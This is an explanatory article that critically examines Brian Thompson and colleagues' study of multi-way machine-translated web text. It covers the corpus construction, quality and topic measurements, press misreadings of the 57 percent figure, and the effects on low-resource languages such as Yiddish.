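# Brian Thompson's finding that low-quality English text is what gets machine-translated

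## How the study found text translated into many languages

Machine translation (MT) is translation by software. Free MT has been available online since late 1997, and it lets anyone with a website publish the same page in dozens of languages for almost nothing. Some of that text ends up in the web archives that developers use to train language models. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, set out to measure how much of it there is. They found that text which exists in many languages tends to be badly translated. They also found a selection bias in what gets translated into many languages. That text is shorter, more predictable and more often casual opinion than text that exists in only two languages. Much of it seems to start as low-effort English articles published to earn advertising money. The problem should be worst in low-resource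 languages, which have little digital text for training language software and where translations make up a large part of what is online.

Brian Thompson, the lead author, is a machine translation researcher at Amazon. His earlier work includes Vecalign, a program that matches sentences with their translations, and code for filtering bad translations out of web data. The idea for the study came from elsewhere in the company. Mehak Dhaliwal, an intern on the study, told Vice (*A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*) that several colleagues who work on machine translation and grew up speaking low-resource languages had noticed that much of the internet in their own language looked machine-translated.

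To check that impression, Thompson and colleagues counted the languages in which each sentence appeared, rather than searching pages for translationese, the traces in wording or grammar that show a text was translated. A sentence that appears in ten languages is more likely to have been translated by software than by people, because software is far cheaper than paying for nine human translations. This method required a corpus that records every language in which a given sentence appears, and none existed at web scale.

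### Building the corpus

They started from ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs that Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl in *CCMatrix* (2021). Common Crawl is a free public archive of web pages from which most open training corpora are built. *CCMatrix* used 32 snapshots of the archive, dated December 2017 to February 2020, with 71 billion unique sentences in 90 languages. The text had already been through some cleaning, so the low-quality articles in the study had passed a quality filter. An earlier version of the paper (Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues, 2019) describes how software deletes repeated paragraphs, identifies the language of each document, and throws out documents with high perplexity, meaning those that a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts poorly.

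The pairing relies on LASER, a model that Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, trained on existing translations in 93 languages. LASER turns a sentence into an embedding, here a list of 1,024 numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists whatever language they are in. The obvious rule would be to call two sentences translations whenever their embeddings are close enough. That works unevenly, because the same degree of closeness does not mean the same thing everywhere in the space. Schwenk and colleagues therefore used a margin score, which compares the closeness of two sentences $x$ and $y$ with the closeness of each to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other language:

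$$M(x,y)=\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\sum_{z\in NN_k(x)}\frac{\cos(x,z)}{2k}+\sum_{z\in NN_k(y)}\frac{\cos(y,z)}{2k}}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and $k$ is 16. A pair enters ccMatrix if its score is at least about 1.06, which means the two sentences are about 6 percent more similar than the average for their neighbours. They need not come from the same website or from related pages. Comparing every language with every other would have taken too much computing time, so Schwenk and colleagues covered 1,197 language pairs and relied on 27 "bridge" languages to connect the rest.

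Thompson and colleagues then merged these pairs into translation tuples, which are sets of sentences in different languages that the corpus lists as translations of one another. A sentence's multi-way parallelism is the number of languages in its tuple, and three or more counts as multi-way.

The merging is greedy, taking the pairs in order of margin score, best first, and never revisiting a decision. In the paper's toy example, neither sentence in the English–Spanish pair "hello"/"hola" is in the new corpus yet, so the pair starts a tuple. The English–Portuguese pair "hello"/"olá" comes next. Only "hello" is already in the corpus, so "olá" joins its tuple, which now has three languages. If the Spanish–Portuguese pair "hola"/"olá" comes up later, nothing changes because both sentences are already in the corpus.

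In that case nothing is lost. But suppose French "bonjour" and Italian "ciao" had already started a tuple of their own, and only then did the weaker match "hello"/"bonjour" come up. Both sentences have places, so the two tuples stay separate, although together they would cover five languages. The paper does not discuss this case, which would make the counts too low. Errors can also go the other way, since one wrong match is enough to pull an unrelated sentence into a tuple and raise its count. (Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the paper's text here. The simplified pseudocode in the appendix, taken literally, moves one of the two sentences into the other's tuple, even though a comment in the same listing agrees with the text.)

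ccMatrix supplied 10.9 billion pairs, or 21.7 billion sentences with repetitions. Keeping each sentence only once left 7.9 billion. Some tuples then still held several versions of a sentence in one language, mostly with different punctuation or capital letters, and Thompson and colleagues kept the best-scoring one. The final corpus has 6.38 billion unique sentences in 2.19 billion tuples.

| Languages in the tuple | Sentences (millions) | Share of sentences | Tuples (millions) | Share of tuples |
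|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,736 | 42.9% | 1,368 | 62.5% |
| 3–4 | 1,895 | 29.7% | 573 | 26.2% |
| 5–7 | 1,004 | 15.7% | 177 | 8.1% |
| 8 or more | 745 | 11.7% | 70 | 3.2% |

Most tuples have only two languages. Most sentences nevertheless sit in larger tuples, simply because a larger tuple contains more sentences.

### What the 57.1 percent counts

The last three rows add up to 3.64 billion sentences, or 57.1 percent of the sentences in the corpus. The corpus includes a sentence only if the mining found at least one translation of it, so it leaves out pages that exist in a single language. The press mistook the figure for a share of the whole web.

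The paper doesn't correct for this, but a rough correction is possible. Before near-duplicates were removed, the corpus had 7.9 billion unique sentences, out of the 71 billion that went into ccMatrix. So about 11 percent of sentences had a detected translation, and roughly 5 or 6 percent had translations in two or more other languages. The largest languages dominate these averages, and the share of sentences with a translation varies a lot between languages.

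Vice reported that over half of the sentences on the web were translations. Digital Trends, in *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge*, widened this to content that AI had either written or translated. By September 2024, Business Insider India had left out translation and said in *The internet has more AI-generated content today than human-created* that 57 percent of internet content was AI-generated. Techdirt, in *Research Suggests A Large Proportion Of Web Material*, made a different mistake and gave the number of tuples, 2.19 billion, as the number of sentences with multi-way translations. The actual number of sentences is higher.

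The text in the study can't be AI-generated in the usual sense, because the last crawl is from February 2020 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Pew Research Center has better numbers on AI writing in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). It ran a detector over 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of them. That figure covers writing and substantial editing by AI, but doesn't measure how much of the web is translation.

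### Did software do the translating?

The corpus shows only that many sentences exist in several languages. To argue that software produced the translations, Thompson and colleagues used CometQE, a quality estimation model that scores a translation against the original text without needing a human translation for reference. They gave it a million random sentence pairs in each of eight directions: English to and from German, Japanese and Chinese, and French to and from German.

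The average score was 74.5 for sentences in two-language tuples, 72.7 for three or four languages, 70.4 for five to seven, and 68.3 for eight or more. Scores declined in all eight translation directions, from 3.3 points for Japanese to English up to 8.8 for Chinese to English. Because highly parallel sentences are shorter, Thompson and colleagues also compared sentences of similar length. The gap remained at every length in the French–German data, and they describe the other pairs as very similar.

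The researchers infer that text in more languages is translated worse, and that worse translation means more MT. They measured the first part, but the second needs more support, since people also produce bad translations. Software is the likelier explanation because hiring people to translate into eight or more languages is expensive. The paper gives no CometQE scores for translations known to be human or machine, so readers can't convert the 6.2-point gap into a percentage of MT. Both ends of the scale probably mix human and machine translation. Some two-language text is surely MT, and professionals translate some text into many languages, such as the documents of the United Nations and the European Parliament.

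CometQE is a possible weak point. Its developers trained it on human ratings from WMT, an annual machine translation competition whose texts are very different from web text. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite work showing that such models get less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, but also work in which quality estimation did well on noisy web data. A loss of accuracy would matter for the comparison mainly if it affected some groups more than others. That could happen here because the highly parallel sentences include far more casual opinion, and the study controls for length but not for topic. If CometQE scores chatty text too low, that would account for part of the decline.

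Wrong matches seem a more serious worry, and the paper mentions mining errors only in general terms. A sentence that was never a translation gets a low score, just as a bad translation does. Wrong matches should become more common as tuples grow. The mining matched the sentences in a tuple of two directly, but in a tuple of ten, the English and German sentences may be linked only through a Spanish one, with a small shift in meaning at each step. Scores could then fall as tuples get larger even if humans had done all the translation.

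The documentation for the study's code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces as *Code for "A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated"*, includes seven sample tuples. One pairs the English "My goal became to simply sit" with a Japanese sentence that means roughly "Teacher, let's at least sit down". Another pairs "22% Health and Wellnes" with Polish for "-21% blood and beauty". Neither pair came from human or machine translation. A third sample does look like machine translation. Its English sentence says that "the two most dangerous drugs — and tobacco" are on sale almost everywhere, with a word evidently missing before "and". The German, Norwegian, Chinese and Korean versions have the same gap, which a human translator would probably have noticed. The Dutch sentence in that tuple is fluent, names alcohol and nicotine, and appears to have been written independently on the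 same subject. Seven samples are too few to show how common either pattern is.

Larger checks of the matching gave mixed results. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), human auditors judged samples from WikiMatrix, a corpus mined from Wikipedia with the same LASER margin method, and found two-thirds of the pairs misaligned on average. The samples were small and some auditors were not experts. Wikipedia is also hard to match, because its articles on the same subject in two languages are often written separately. ccMatrix appears to be cleaner, at least for large languages. Schwenk and colleagues trained English–German translation systems only on a filtered part of it, and on the 2019 WMT news test these beat the best single systems trained on the competition's own data, which would be surprising if most of the pairs were wrong. There is still no direct test in which bilingual readers look at a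 few hundred pairs from each row of the table and separate bad translations from non-translations.

LASER provides a second line of evidence for MT. Using texts from WMT 2022, Thompson and colleagues compared LASER similarity scores for human translations and for the output of five online MT systems. The machine output scored higher in all seven translation directions they tested, by about 2.8 percentage points on average. They think this is because LASER was itself built from a small MT model. They also found that highly parallel sentences have higher margin scores, as one would expect if more of them are MT.

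This result also counts somewhat against the wrong-match explanation, since mismatched sentences ought to have low margins, but it may be weaker evidence than it looks. For each sentence, the merging algorithm stores the score of the first pair that adds it, which is its best match. A sentence with nine matches will tend to have a better best match than a sentence with one, even if all the translations are equally good. If the paper's margin analysis uses those stored scores, some of the rise in margins comes from taking the best of more matches.

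LASER scores also determined which text got into ccMatrix. If machine output scores higher, more of it clears the 1.06 threshold, and MT makes up a larger share of the corpus than of the web's translated text. The same bias could exaggerate the link between MT and parallelism, because a page that people had translated into eight languages might lose a few versions at the threshold and appear in the table with only five. The paper lists LASER's bias toward MT as a limitation but doesn't estimate its effect.

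None of the eight CometQE directions involves a low-resource language, so the argument for those languages is indirect. Their translated sentences tend to be in large tuples, and large tuples tended to contain poor translations in the languages that CometQE could score. The best independent support comes from the builders of ParaCrawl, another corpus of web translations. They told Thompson and colleagues that their simple rules for removing pages made with common translation plug-ins had removed most of the translated text they had collected in low-resource languages that popular MT systems support.

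## What kind of English text gets translated into many languages

Sentences that exist in ten languages differ from sentences that exist in two more than they would if people machine-translated web pages at random. Thompson and colleagues compared sentence length in five languages, but predictability and topic only in English.

All of these comparisons use text in exactly two languages as the baseline. Only 9.4 percent of the English sentences that went into ccMatrix have a detected translation, so the study leaves out the rest. Two-language text may well be more formal than average, since governments and companies in bilingual countries publish a lot of it, while untranslated English includes many forum posts and comments. A random sample of the English web could therefore be as chatty as the widely translated text. Thompson and colleagues claim only that widely translated text differs from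 text translated into a single language. To show that it is not a fair sample of the web, someone would have to run the same measurements on English sentences with no detected translation.

### Length and predictability

English sentences average 103.7 characters if they exist in two languages and 59.9 if they exist in eight or more, a drop of 42 percent. The average also falls in German (from 95.2 to 71.6), French (96.8 to 70.0), Chinese (27.8 to 19.1) and Japanese (25.2 to 22.3). For all five, it falls at every step from two languages to eight or more.

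Some of this could be a side effect of how the mining works. If a site publishes a page in ten languages, every sentence on it should end up in a tuple of ten. But translators have more opportunities to split a long sentence in two or drop a clause, and the mining may fail to match a translation changed in that way. As a hypothetical example, if nine in ten versions of the short sentences were matched, and six in ten versions of the long ones, the short sentences would land in tuples of about nine and the long ones in tuples of about six, although they came from the same page. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that biases in the mining could affect their results, but they don't report how often it misses long sentences.

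Stock phrases are another possible cause. ccMatrix compares sentences without regard to the pages they came from, so "Thank you for your message" on an English site can match the same courtesy on unrelated Polish and Korean sites. The sentence then counts as existing in several languages although nobody translated it. Two features of the method reduce this effect. The corpus keeps each distinct sentence only once, however many pages use it, and the margin score can exclude common sentences. Schwenk and colleagues pointed out that if all of a sentence's nearest neighbours are valid translations, the average similarity in the denominator is high and the margin is small, so correct pairs can fall below the threshold. They raised the number of neighbours from 4 to 16 to reduce this problem, which presumably also let some stock phrases back in.

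Repeating the analysis on a different corpus could settle how much chance matches matter. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (2020) describes CCAligned, whose builders paired whole web pages and then matched sentences only within each pair. If highly parallel sentences were also shorter in CCAligned, stock phrases on unrelated pages couldn't be the reason. Thompson and colleagues chose ccMatrix over corpora of that kind because it was the largest available.

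To measure predictability, they used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and computed the perplexity of English sentences. For a sentence of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1,\dots,w_N$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Short sentences tend to score higher, because the model has little or no context for the first few words. Since highly parallel sentences are short, a plain comparison could have made them look less predictable than they are. Thompson and colleagues therefore compared sentences of similar length, and found that median perplexity fell as parallelism rose. They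 present this only as a graph, so it is hard to put an exact size on the effect.

Low perplexity does not necessarily mean low quality. Clichés are predictable, but so are clear sentences on familiar subjects, and the pipeline behind ccMatrix treated low perplexity as a reason to keep a document. The study also measures the English sentence in each tuple whether it is the original or a translation. Translators tend to simplify, so if many of these sentences were translated into English, some of their predictability would come from the translation rather than from the kind of text people chose to translate.

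### Conversation and opinion

Professional linguists sorted 10,000 randomly selected English sentences into 20 topics. The share in "Conversation/Opinion" was 22.5 percent for sentences available in two languages, 29.9 percent for three or four, 33.3 percent for five to seven, and 40.1 percent for eight or more. Thompson and colleagues don't state how many sentences were in each group, but the rise is too big to be sampling noise. Even if the top group had only 1,200 sentences, roughly what its share of the whole corpus would predict, the margin of error on the 40.1 percent would be about three points.

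Shares add up to 100 percent, so when one topic grows this much, the others shrink. News, for example, falls from 12.2 to 9.5 percent. The paper doesn't separate the two effects, so the last two columns below leave out Conversation/Opinion and show shares recalculated from the paper's table for the larger topics and religion.

| Topic | 2 languages | 8 or more | 2 languages, recalculated | 8 or more, recalculated |
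|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation/Opinion | 22.5% | 40.1% | – | – |
| News/Information | 12.2% | 9.5% | 15.7% | 15.9% |
| Business/Industry/Finance | 10.6% | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Books/Arts/Entertainment | 8.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Law/Government | 7.2% | 4.8% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Jobs/Education | 6.6% | 5.0% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Beauty/Fitness/Health | 6.5% | 6.4% | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| Religion | 3.4% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 9.0% |

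News stays near 16 percent of what remains, law slips from about 9 to 8, and business falls from about 14 to 11. So the shift in topics is mostly the growth of one category, though religion also rises from about 4 to 9 percent. This may be because churches and missionary groups have long translated scripture into as many languages as they can, mostly with human translators. Low-effort articles written for advertising money would not explain the rise in religion.

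Because so much depends on Conversation/Opinion, it matters what the linguists put there. Their list of topics was based on the categories of Google's Topics API. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (Beugin and McDaniel, 2024) describes the API as an advertising system in which the browser sorts the websites a person visits into interests and passes some of those interests to advertisers. The linguists' list is an adaptation, since it includes religion, which Google left out along with other sensitive subjects. It still looks like a list made for selling things. Cars, real estate, shopping and pets each have a topic, while science, family and relationships have none.

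Under the written guidelines, the linguists had to label each sentence by its topic and ignore the kind of text it came from. For example, a line of fiction about a warrior named Aiden who had complete faith in himself and a forum user telling someone to leave them alone both go under Conversation/Opinion. *Organize the Web* (2025), which sorts web pages by topic to select training data for language models, has a similar rule for literary text. But its list of topics includes "Social Life", which covers family, friends and relationships, so a sentence about people can get a more specific label.

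The linguists also had an "Other/Cannot tell" option, but they used it for no more than 0.7 percent of sentences at any level of parallelism. That is remarkably little for isolated sentences, many of them only a few words long. The guidelines allowed a web search of up to 30 seconds, which would have helped with some, but it seems likely that many sentences with no clear subject went into Conversation/Opinion by default. If so, the category mixes advice columns, chat, dialogue from novels and sentences that could have come from anywhere, and "casual opinion" describes only part of it.

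This makes length a problem for the topic result. A short sentence contains fewer clues to its topic. "You have to decide for yourself" could come from a guide to pensions or a romance novel, and a linguist who sees it alone will probably call it conversation either way. Thompson and colleagues compared sentences of similar length when they measured perplexity and translation quality, but they report no such check for topic. Their other figures suggest that one is needed. Highly parallel English sentences average 59.9 characters, or about ten or eleven words, while the highly parallel Conversation/Opinion sentences that the researchers read closely typically had five to ten words, so sentences in this category do seem to be shorter than average. Comparing topics among sentences of similar length would need no new labelling, and until someone does it, nobody can say how much of the 17.6-point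 rise is a change in subject matter.

### The articles behind the sentences

Thompson and colleagues took a random sample of 100 highly parallel sentences from Conversation/Opinion and read them. The sentences were too short to say much about, so the researchers searched the web for them. "The vast majority" came from articles that they judged to be low quality, meaning that writing them took little or no expertise or preparation. Among the subjects were six tips for new boat owners, deciding to be happy, making careful choices, and getting colleagues to take you more seriously. (Vice gave five to ten words as the typical length of highly parallel sentences in general, but the figure describes only this sample.)

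A sample of 100 sentences is enough to establish a large majority. If "the vast majority" meant 80 of them, the true share among sentences of this kind would probably be between 71 and 87 percent. But the paper gives neither the count nor the criteria for rating an article as low quality. The researchers also knew that every sentence they looked up was highly parallel, and may have expected to find poor articles.

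They don't report inspecting any two-language sentences in the same way, and this weakens the result more than the size of the sample does. Conversation/Opinion already makes up 22.5 percent of the two-language text. If most of those sentences also come from articles like the one for boat owners, the inspection describes casual English writing on the web in general, and low effort has little to do with how many languages a text is translated into. The only bias would then be that highly parallel text contains a larger share of such writing. If the two-language sentences instead come mainly from novels, interviews and personal blogs, the case for a bias toward low-effort articles is much stronger. Looking up 100 two-language sentences to check would take a few days at most.

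Searching for the sentences may also have biased the sample. The crawls ended in February 2020, and a later search for a five-word sentence finds pages that contain it now, which may not include the page that Common Crawl saved. Search engines also favour pages built to rank well, including a lot of generic advice. This could matter for a sentence about deciding to be happy, but it hardly matters for "six tips for new boat owners", which is specific enough to lead to one article or copies of it.

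Thompson and colleagues call this a limited investigation and say more work would be needed to know whether the finding extends to other topics, languages and levels of parallelism. Even if every Conversation/Opinion sentence in the top group came from a low-effort article, those sentences would make up only 40 percent of the group, and the inspection did not cover the rest.

### English originals and advertising money

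The researchers inferred from the same articles that the text was originally written in English. They looked for translationese and other errors that would suggest people or software had translated it into English, and found none.

Translationese can be hard to see. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gives the example of "a silly thing happened", which a translator may render word for word as "en fånig sak hände", though a Swede would more naturally write "något fånigt hände" ("something silly happened"). The literal version is understandable, and translationese is not generally a sign of a bad translation. In *Human Raters Cannot Distinguish English Translations from Original English Texts* (Wein, 2023), eight graduate students with a background in linguistics read 120 English passages, half of them originals and half human translations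 from six languages. They correctly judged whether a passage was a translation 49.7 percent of the time, no better than guessing. All eight agreed that nine of the passages were originals, but six of those nine were translations.

So the absence of visible translationese is weak evidence against a good human translation. It is better evidence against MT, which Wein didn't test and which leaves different traces. MT from before 2020 often contained outright errors, and Thompson and colleagues were translation researchers with whole articles to read, while Wein's students saw passages of 90 to 300 tokens. The articles also seem unlikely to be human translations into English, because few people would pay someone to translate six tips on owning a boat. Most of the articles Thompson and colleagues found were probably first written in English. But they searched only for English sentences, and someone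 who started from Spanish or Russian ones might find other articles first written in those languages.

The share of ccMatrix sentence pairs that include English doesn't show whether large tuples began in English. Schwenk and colleagues found that only 2.9 billion of the 10.8 billion pairs, or 27 percent, include English, but this is about what we would expect if large tuples did begin in English. An English sentence translated into nine other languages can produce 45 pairs, because every version matches every other, and only nine of those pairs include English.

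Software could test translation direction on a much larger scale. *Machine Translation Models are Zero-Shot Detectors of Translation Direction* (2024) describes a method that uses an MT model to estimate how probable each sentence in a pair is as a translation of the other. Translations tend to be more predictable from their originals than the reverse, so the less probable sentence is more likely to be the original. For human translations, the method picks the right direction 66 percent of the time on single sentences and 80 percent on documents of ten sentences or more. It is more accurate on output from neural MT, which became standard in the late 2010s.

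A method with 66 percent accuracy is poor at judging a single sentence, but it can help estimate what share of a large sample started in English. Suppose a fraction $s$ of sentence pairs really started in English, and the method is equally accurate in both directions. It will then label a fraction $0.66s+0.34(1-s)$ as English in origin. If it labelled 60 percent of the sample that way, $s$ would be about 81 percent. The main obstacle is that the method's underlying assumption fails for output from pre-neural MT systems, and some of the translations in the crawls are surely that old.

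Thompson and colleagues present the advertising motive as a guess, writing that the English articles were "likely" produced to earn advertising revenue and that the translations were "again likely" made for the same purpose. They don't report a count of advertisements or who owned the sites. The guess is reasonable, because an article that anyone could write will earn little per reader, and free MT brings in more readers at almost no cost. But other explanations also fit the articles. A company that sells boat insurance might publish tips for new owners to attract customers. A blogger might install a translation plug-in and forget about it, in which case the bias comes from the kinds of sites that install plug-ins, rather than from anyone choosing low-effort articles to translate.

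Some later accounts are more definite than the study. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Machine-Translated Web* reports as a finding that the content favours "listicles intended to drive ad revenue". Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, cite the study for the claim that the content is "typically used for search engine optimization". That phrase is their own, and it doesn't mean the same thing as seeking ad revenue. Search engine optimization is writing and arranging pages to rank higher in search results, which people do to sell products or links as well as advertising space. Common Crawl stores the source code of the pages it collects, so researchers could check how many of the English articles and their translations contained advertising-network code.

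## How the bias carries into low-resource-language web text

Nobody has labelled the topics of web text in the smaller languages of the corpus. Thompson and colleagues argue from their English measurements that the same bias must turn up there. For that to follow, four things have to be true:

- Most translated text in a low-resource language also exists in many other languages.
- Translated text makes up a large part of everything online in that language.
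- The text that reaches the language in this way differs from two-language text as it does in English.
- A translation keeps the subject of its source text.

We can safely assume that translations keep their subject. An article with six tips for boat owners, for example, is still about boats when translated into Icelandic. The other claims need measurements, and the available measurements cover different sets of languages.

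### What the study measured in smaller languages

The ten smallest languages in the corpus have an average parallelism of 8.6, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest. Most of the difference comes from sentences that exist in eight or more languages.

This gap can be explained without MT. Publishers tend to add large languages first, so a company with an Icelandic website usually has German, French and Spanish ones already, and whatever it publishes in Icelandic is part of a large tuple. Human translation can produce the same pattern. A European Union regulation in Maltese, for example, exists in about two dozen languages. High parallelism in small languages is therefore weak evidence of MT on its own, but the argument about topics only requires the tuples to be large.

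At least one translation was detected for 9.4 percent of English sentences and 17.5 percent of French ones, and Thompson and colleagues report that the share is large in lower-resource languages. This pattern would arise even if websites translated the same amount of English text into every language. A million translated sentences would make up 0.01 percent of the text in a language with ten billion sentences, but 10 percent in a language with ten million.

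The share of web text that is translated is unknown for the 36 smallest of the 90 languages, because the builders of ccMatrix published sentence totals only for the 54 largest. Those 36 include all ten languages with an average parallelism of 8.6, the highest in the study. It would be surprising if the translated share dropped suddenly after the 54th language, but that is an extrapolation.

Two known biases affect the available shares in opposite directions. LASER misses more true translations in low-resource languages, which makes their shares too low. Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, and pages often link to their own translations, so the archive may hold a higher proportion of translated text than the web does. Thompson and colleagues expect combining many crawls to reduce the second bias, but they don't estimate the size of either.

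The weakest step is inferring the topics of text in a particular small language from the topics of English text. The linguists labelled English sentences from tuples of eight or more languages, regardless of which languages they were. Most of these tuples may consist of English and other large languages. Those that include Yoruba, for example, could be a small and unusual subset with far more scripture. Someone could check this with the existing corpus by labelling the English sentences in tuples that include both English and Yoruba, without needing anyone who reads Yoruba.

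### How large the skew could be

The English percentages allow a rough estimate of how much the topic mix could change. Suppose that a share $h$ of a language's translated sentences sits in tuples of eight or more, that the rest sits in tuples of two, and that topics follow the English figures. Conversation/Opinion then makes up

$$40.1h+22.5(1-h)$$

percent of the translated text. If $h$ is 10 percent, that comes to about 24 percent. If $h$ is one half, it comes to about 31 percent. Both mixes are invented, and a real language would also have tuples of three to seven.

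Seven percentage points is a modest difference for such a large change in the mix, and more than two-thirds of the translated sentences in the half-and-half language would still be about something else. The difference is smaller across the language as a whole, because only part of its text is translated. If that part is 40 percent, the seven points shrink to fewer than three. Counting words instead of sentences would reduce the difference further, because highly parallel sentences are short. At English sentence lengths, they would make up half the sentences in the half-and-half language but only about 37 percent of the characters.

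Translation could even make a language's web text less conversational if its own speakers publish mostly in forums, as they do in some small languages.

The kind of article the sentences come from could matter more than the topic. Highly parallel Conversation/Opinion makes up 4 percent of the translated sentences in the first mix and 20 percent in the second. If most of it comes from low-effort articles, as the small English inspection suggests, their share grows about fivefold while the topic figure rises by less than a third. The true increase is probably smaller, because this comparison omits low-effort articles in two-language text, which nobody has counted.

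### An audit of Yiddish web text

The best independent check covers only one language, Yiddish. In *MAMELOSHNLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) audited all 143,708 pages labeled as Yiddish in mC4 to find training text for a Yiddish language model. mC4 is a widely used training corpus in 101 languages, filtered from Common Crawl. Fewer than half the pages came from sources they had verified as native Yiddish.

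| Category | Pages | Share of all pages | Share without the Hebrew pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% | 54.0% |
| Suspected machine translation | 42,765 | 29.8% | 38.1% |
| Hebrew mislabelled as Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% | – |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% | 7.9% |

The last column, recalculated from the page counts, better shows how much of the Yiddish is translated. The language identifier for mC4 confused Hebrew and Yiddish, which share a script. Katz and colleagues describe the shares for native sources and MT as lower bounds, because the "Other" pages include some of each.

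The researchers identified suspected machine translation from web addresses. A site that software has translated into dozens of languages usually marks each version with a language code, such as a subdomain beginning "yi." or a folder called "/yi/". Genuine bilingual publishers do this too, including the Yiddish edition of the *Forward*, a Jewish newspaper. The researchers therefore searched an index of Common Crawl for other language editions of 50 suspected sites and 50 native ones. The suspected sites had a mean of 25 editions. The native sites had fewer than one, presumably because a site with no language code in its address counts as having none.

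The method partly builds in this result, so it is weaker support for using parallelism to find MT than it looks. The researchers treated a page as suspect because its address had a language code, and publishers have little reason to use such codes unless they have several editions. The method would have missed a Yiddish-only site full of machine-translated articles. The native group has a similar problem, since it consists of outlets that the researchers already knew. Still, a language code implies only that there is more than one edition, not that there are 25.

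Vocabulary provides evidence that doesn't depend on addresses. Native Yiddish uses many words of Hebrew and Aramaic origin, which MT tends to replace with Germanic or international ones. Hebrew and Aramaic words made up 10.2 percent of the content words on native pages and 3.6 percent on the suspected pages. Subject matter could explain some of that gap, because a page about online games uses fewer religious and communal words than a Hasidic forum does. But a nearly threefold difference fits well with translation, and so does what the researchers found when they read pages from the sites.

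The suspected sites were mostly gambling, gaming, adult and content-farm sites. Yiddish speakers today live mainly in Hasidic and other strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, so this material is very unlikely to have been written for them. The audit's findings fit Thompson and colleagues' general point that what gets translated into a small language has little to do with its speakers. But this junk is different from the English advice articles. Gaming pages would go under Sports/Games, which shrinks from 3.2 percent of two-language text to 2.2 percent of text in eight or more languages.

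The two corpora may differ. The perplexity filter behind ccMatrix would remove a lot of gambling and adult spam but keep fluent advice articles. Katz and colleagues also counted pages, while Thompson and colleagues counted sentences, and a page of game thumbnails has few sentences. The content farms in the Yiddish data might contain similar advice articles, but the audit doesn't break that category down.

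Two of the three native Yiddish outlets that the researchers give as examples in the audit, Ivelt and Kaveshtiebel, are discussion forums. Machine-translated pages therefore probably make the Yiddish in mC4 less conversational than it would otherwise be, so more translation does not necessarily mean more conversational text.

### Scripture, Wikipedia and languages without MT

The Bible is the main source of web text in many of the smallest languages. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of almost 200 languages built from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Biblical websites supply more than half the documents in up to 25 of its datasets, many of which are for African languages.

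Scripture has extremely high parallelism because people translated it into many languages, usually with great care and for reasons unrelated to advertising. A language whose web text is mostly scripture could have an average parallelism well above 8.6 and almost no low-effort English articles. Its web text would still be a badly skewed sample of how people use the language, but skewed toward religion. High parallelism is therefore enough to conclude that a language's text came from other languages, but not that the source text was poor.

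The same project had native or fluent speakers read random documents in 23 languages. In Yoruba, a West African language, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of "unnatural" text was 0 to 5 percent. If MT made up a large part of the Yoruba web and was still easy to recognize after filtering, the readers should have found more of it.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds. The unnatural category covers word lists for search engines, pages of boilerplate and "very obvious machine translation", so a passable translation counts as natural. The corpus had also been filtered before anyone read it. Judgments varied widely, with one Czech reader calling 34 percent of documents unnatural and another 1 percent, and Oepen and colleagues themselves say that the notion is subjective. The interval for Czech as a whole was 24 to 30 percent, far above Yoruba's, but this doesn't show that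 Czech web text is worse.

The finding doesn't apply to languages that MT systems don't support. The study covers 90 of the most common languages on the web, and Thompson and colleagues don't expect the pattern to extend to the thousands of others. The effect should be strongest in languages that MT supports but whose speakers publish little online. This group grows whenever a free translation service adds a language, since website owners can then translate their pages into it.

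Small editions of Wikipedia get machine-translated text by another route. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Pam, 2025) reproduces the opening of a September 2025 MIT Technology Review article about editions that contributors have filled with machine translations. The article begins with Kenneth Wehr, a German who took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia about four years earlier and started by deleting almost everything in it, because he thought it had no chance of surviving otherwise.

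Machine translations on Wikipedia can be as bad as those on any spam site, but the source text is an encyclopedia article. For a language whose web text comes largely from Wikipedia, the bias toward casual opinion and low-effort advice would be weak or absent even if every sentence were machine-translated. In seven of the HPLT 3.0 datasets, at least a quarter of the documents come from Wikipedia.

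### What has changed since 2020

Thompson and colleagues analysed only text from before March 2020, and they knew of no newer public corpus that would allow the same count. Later studies show much more machine-generated text on the web, but none measures which English text gets translated.

Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, compared two crawls of South Slavic websites made with nearly the same software. They inspected the 250 domains that contributed the most text and removed those dominated by machine-translated text, automatically generated text or severe encoding errors. The removed domains supplied 1 percent of all texts in the crawl from 2021 and 2022, and 15 percent in the 2024 crawl.

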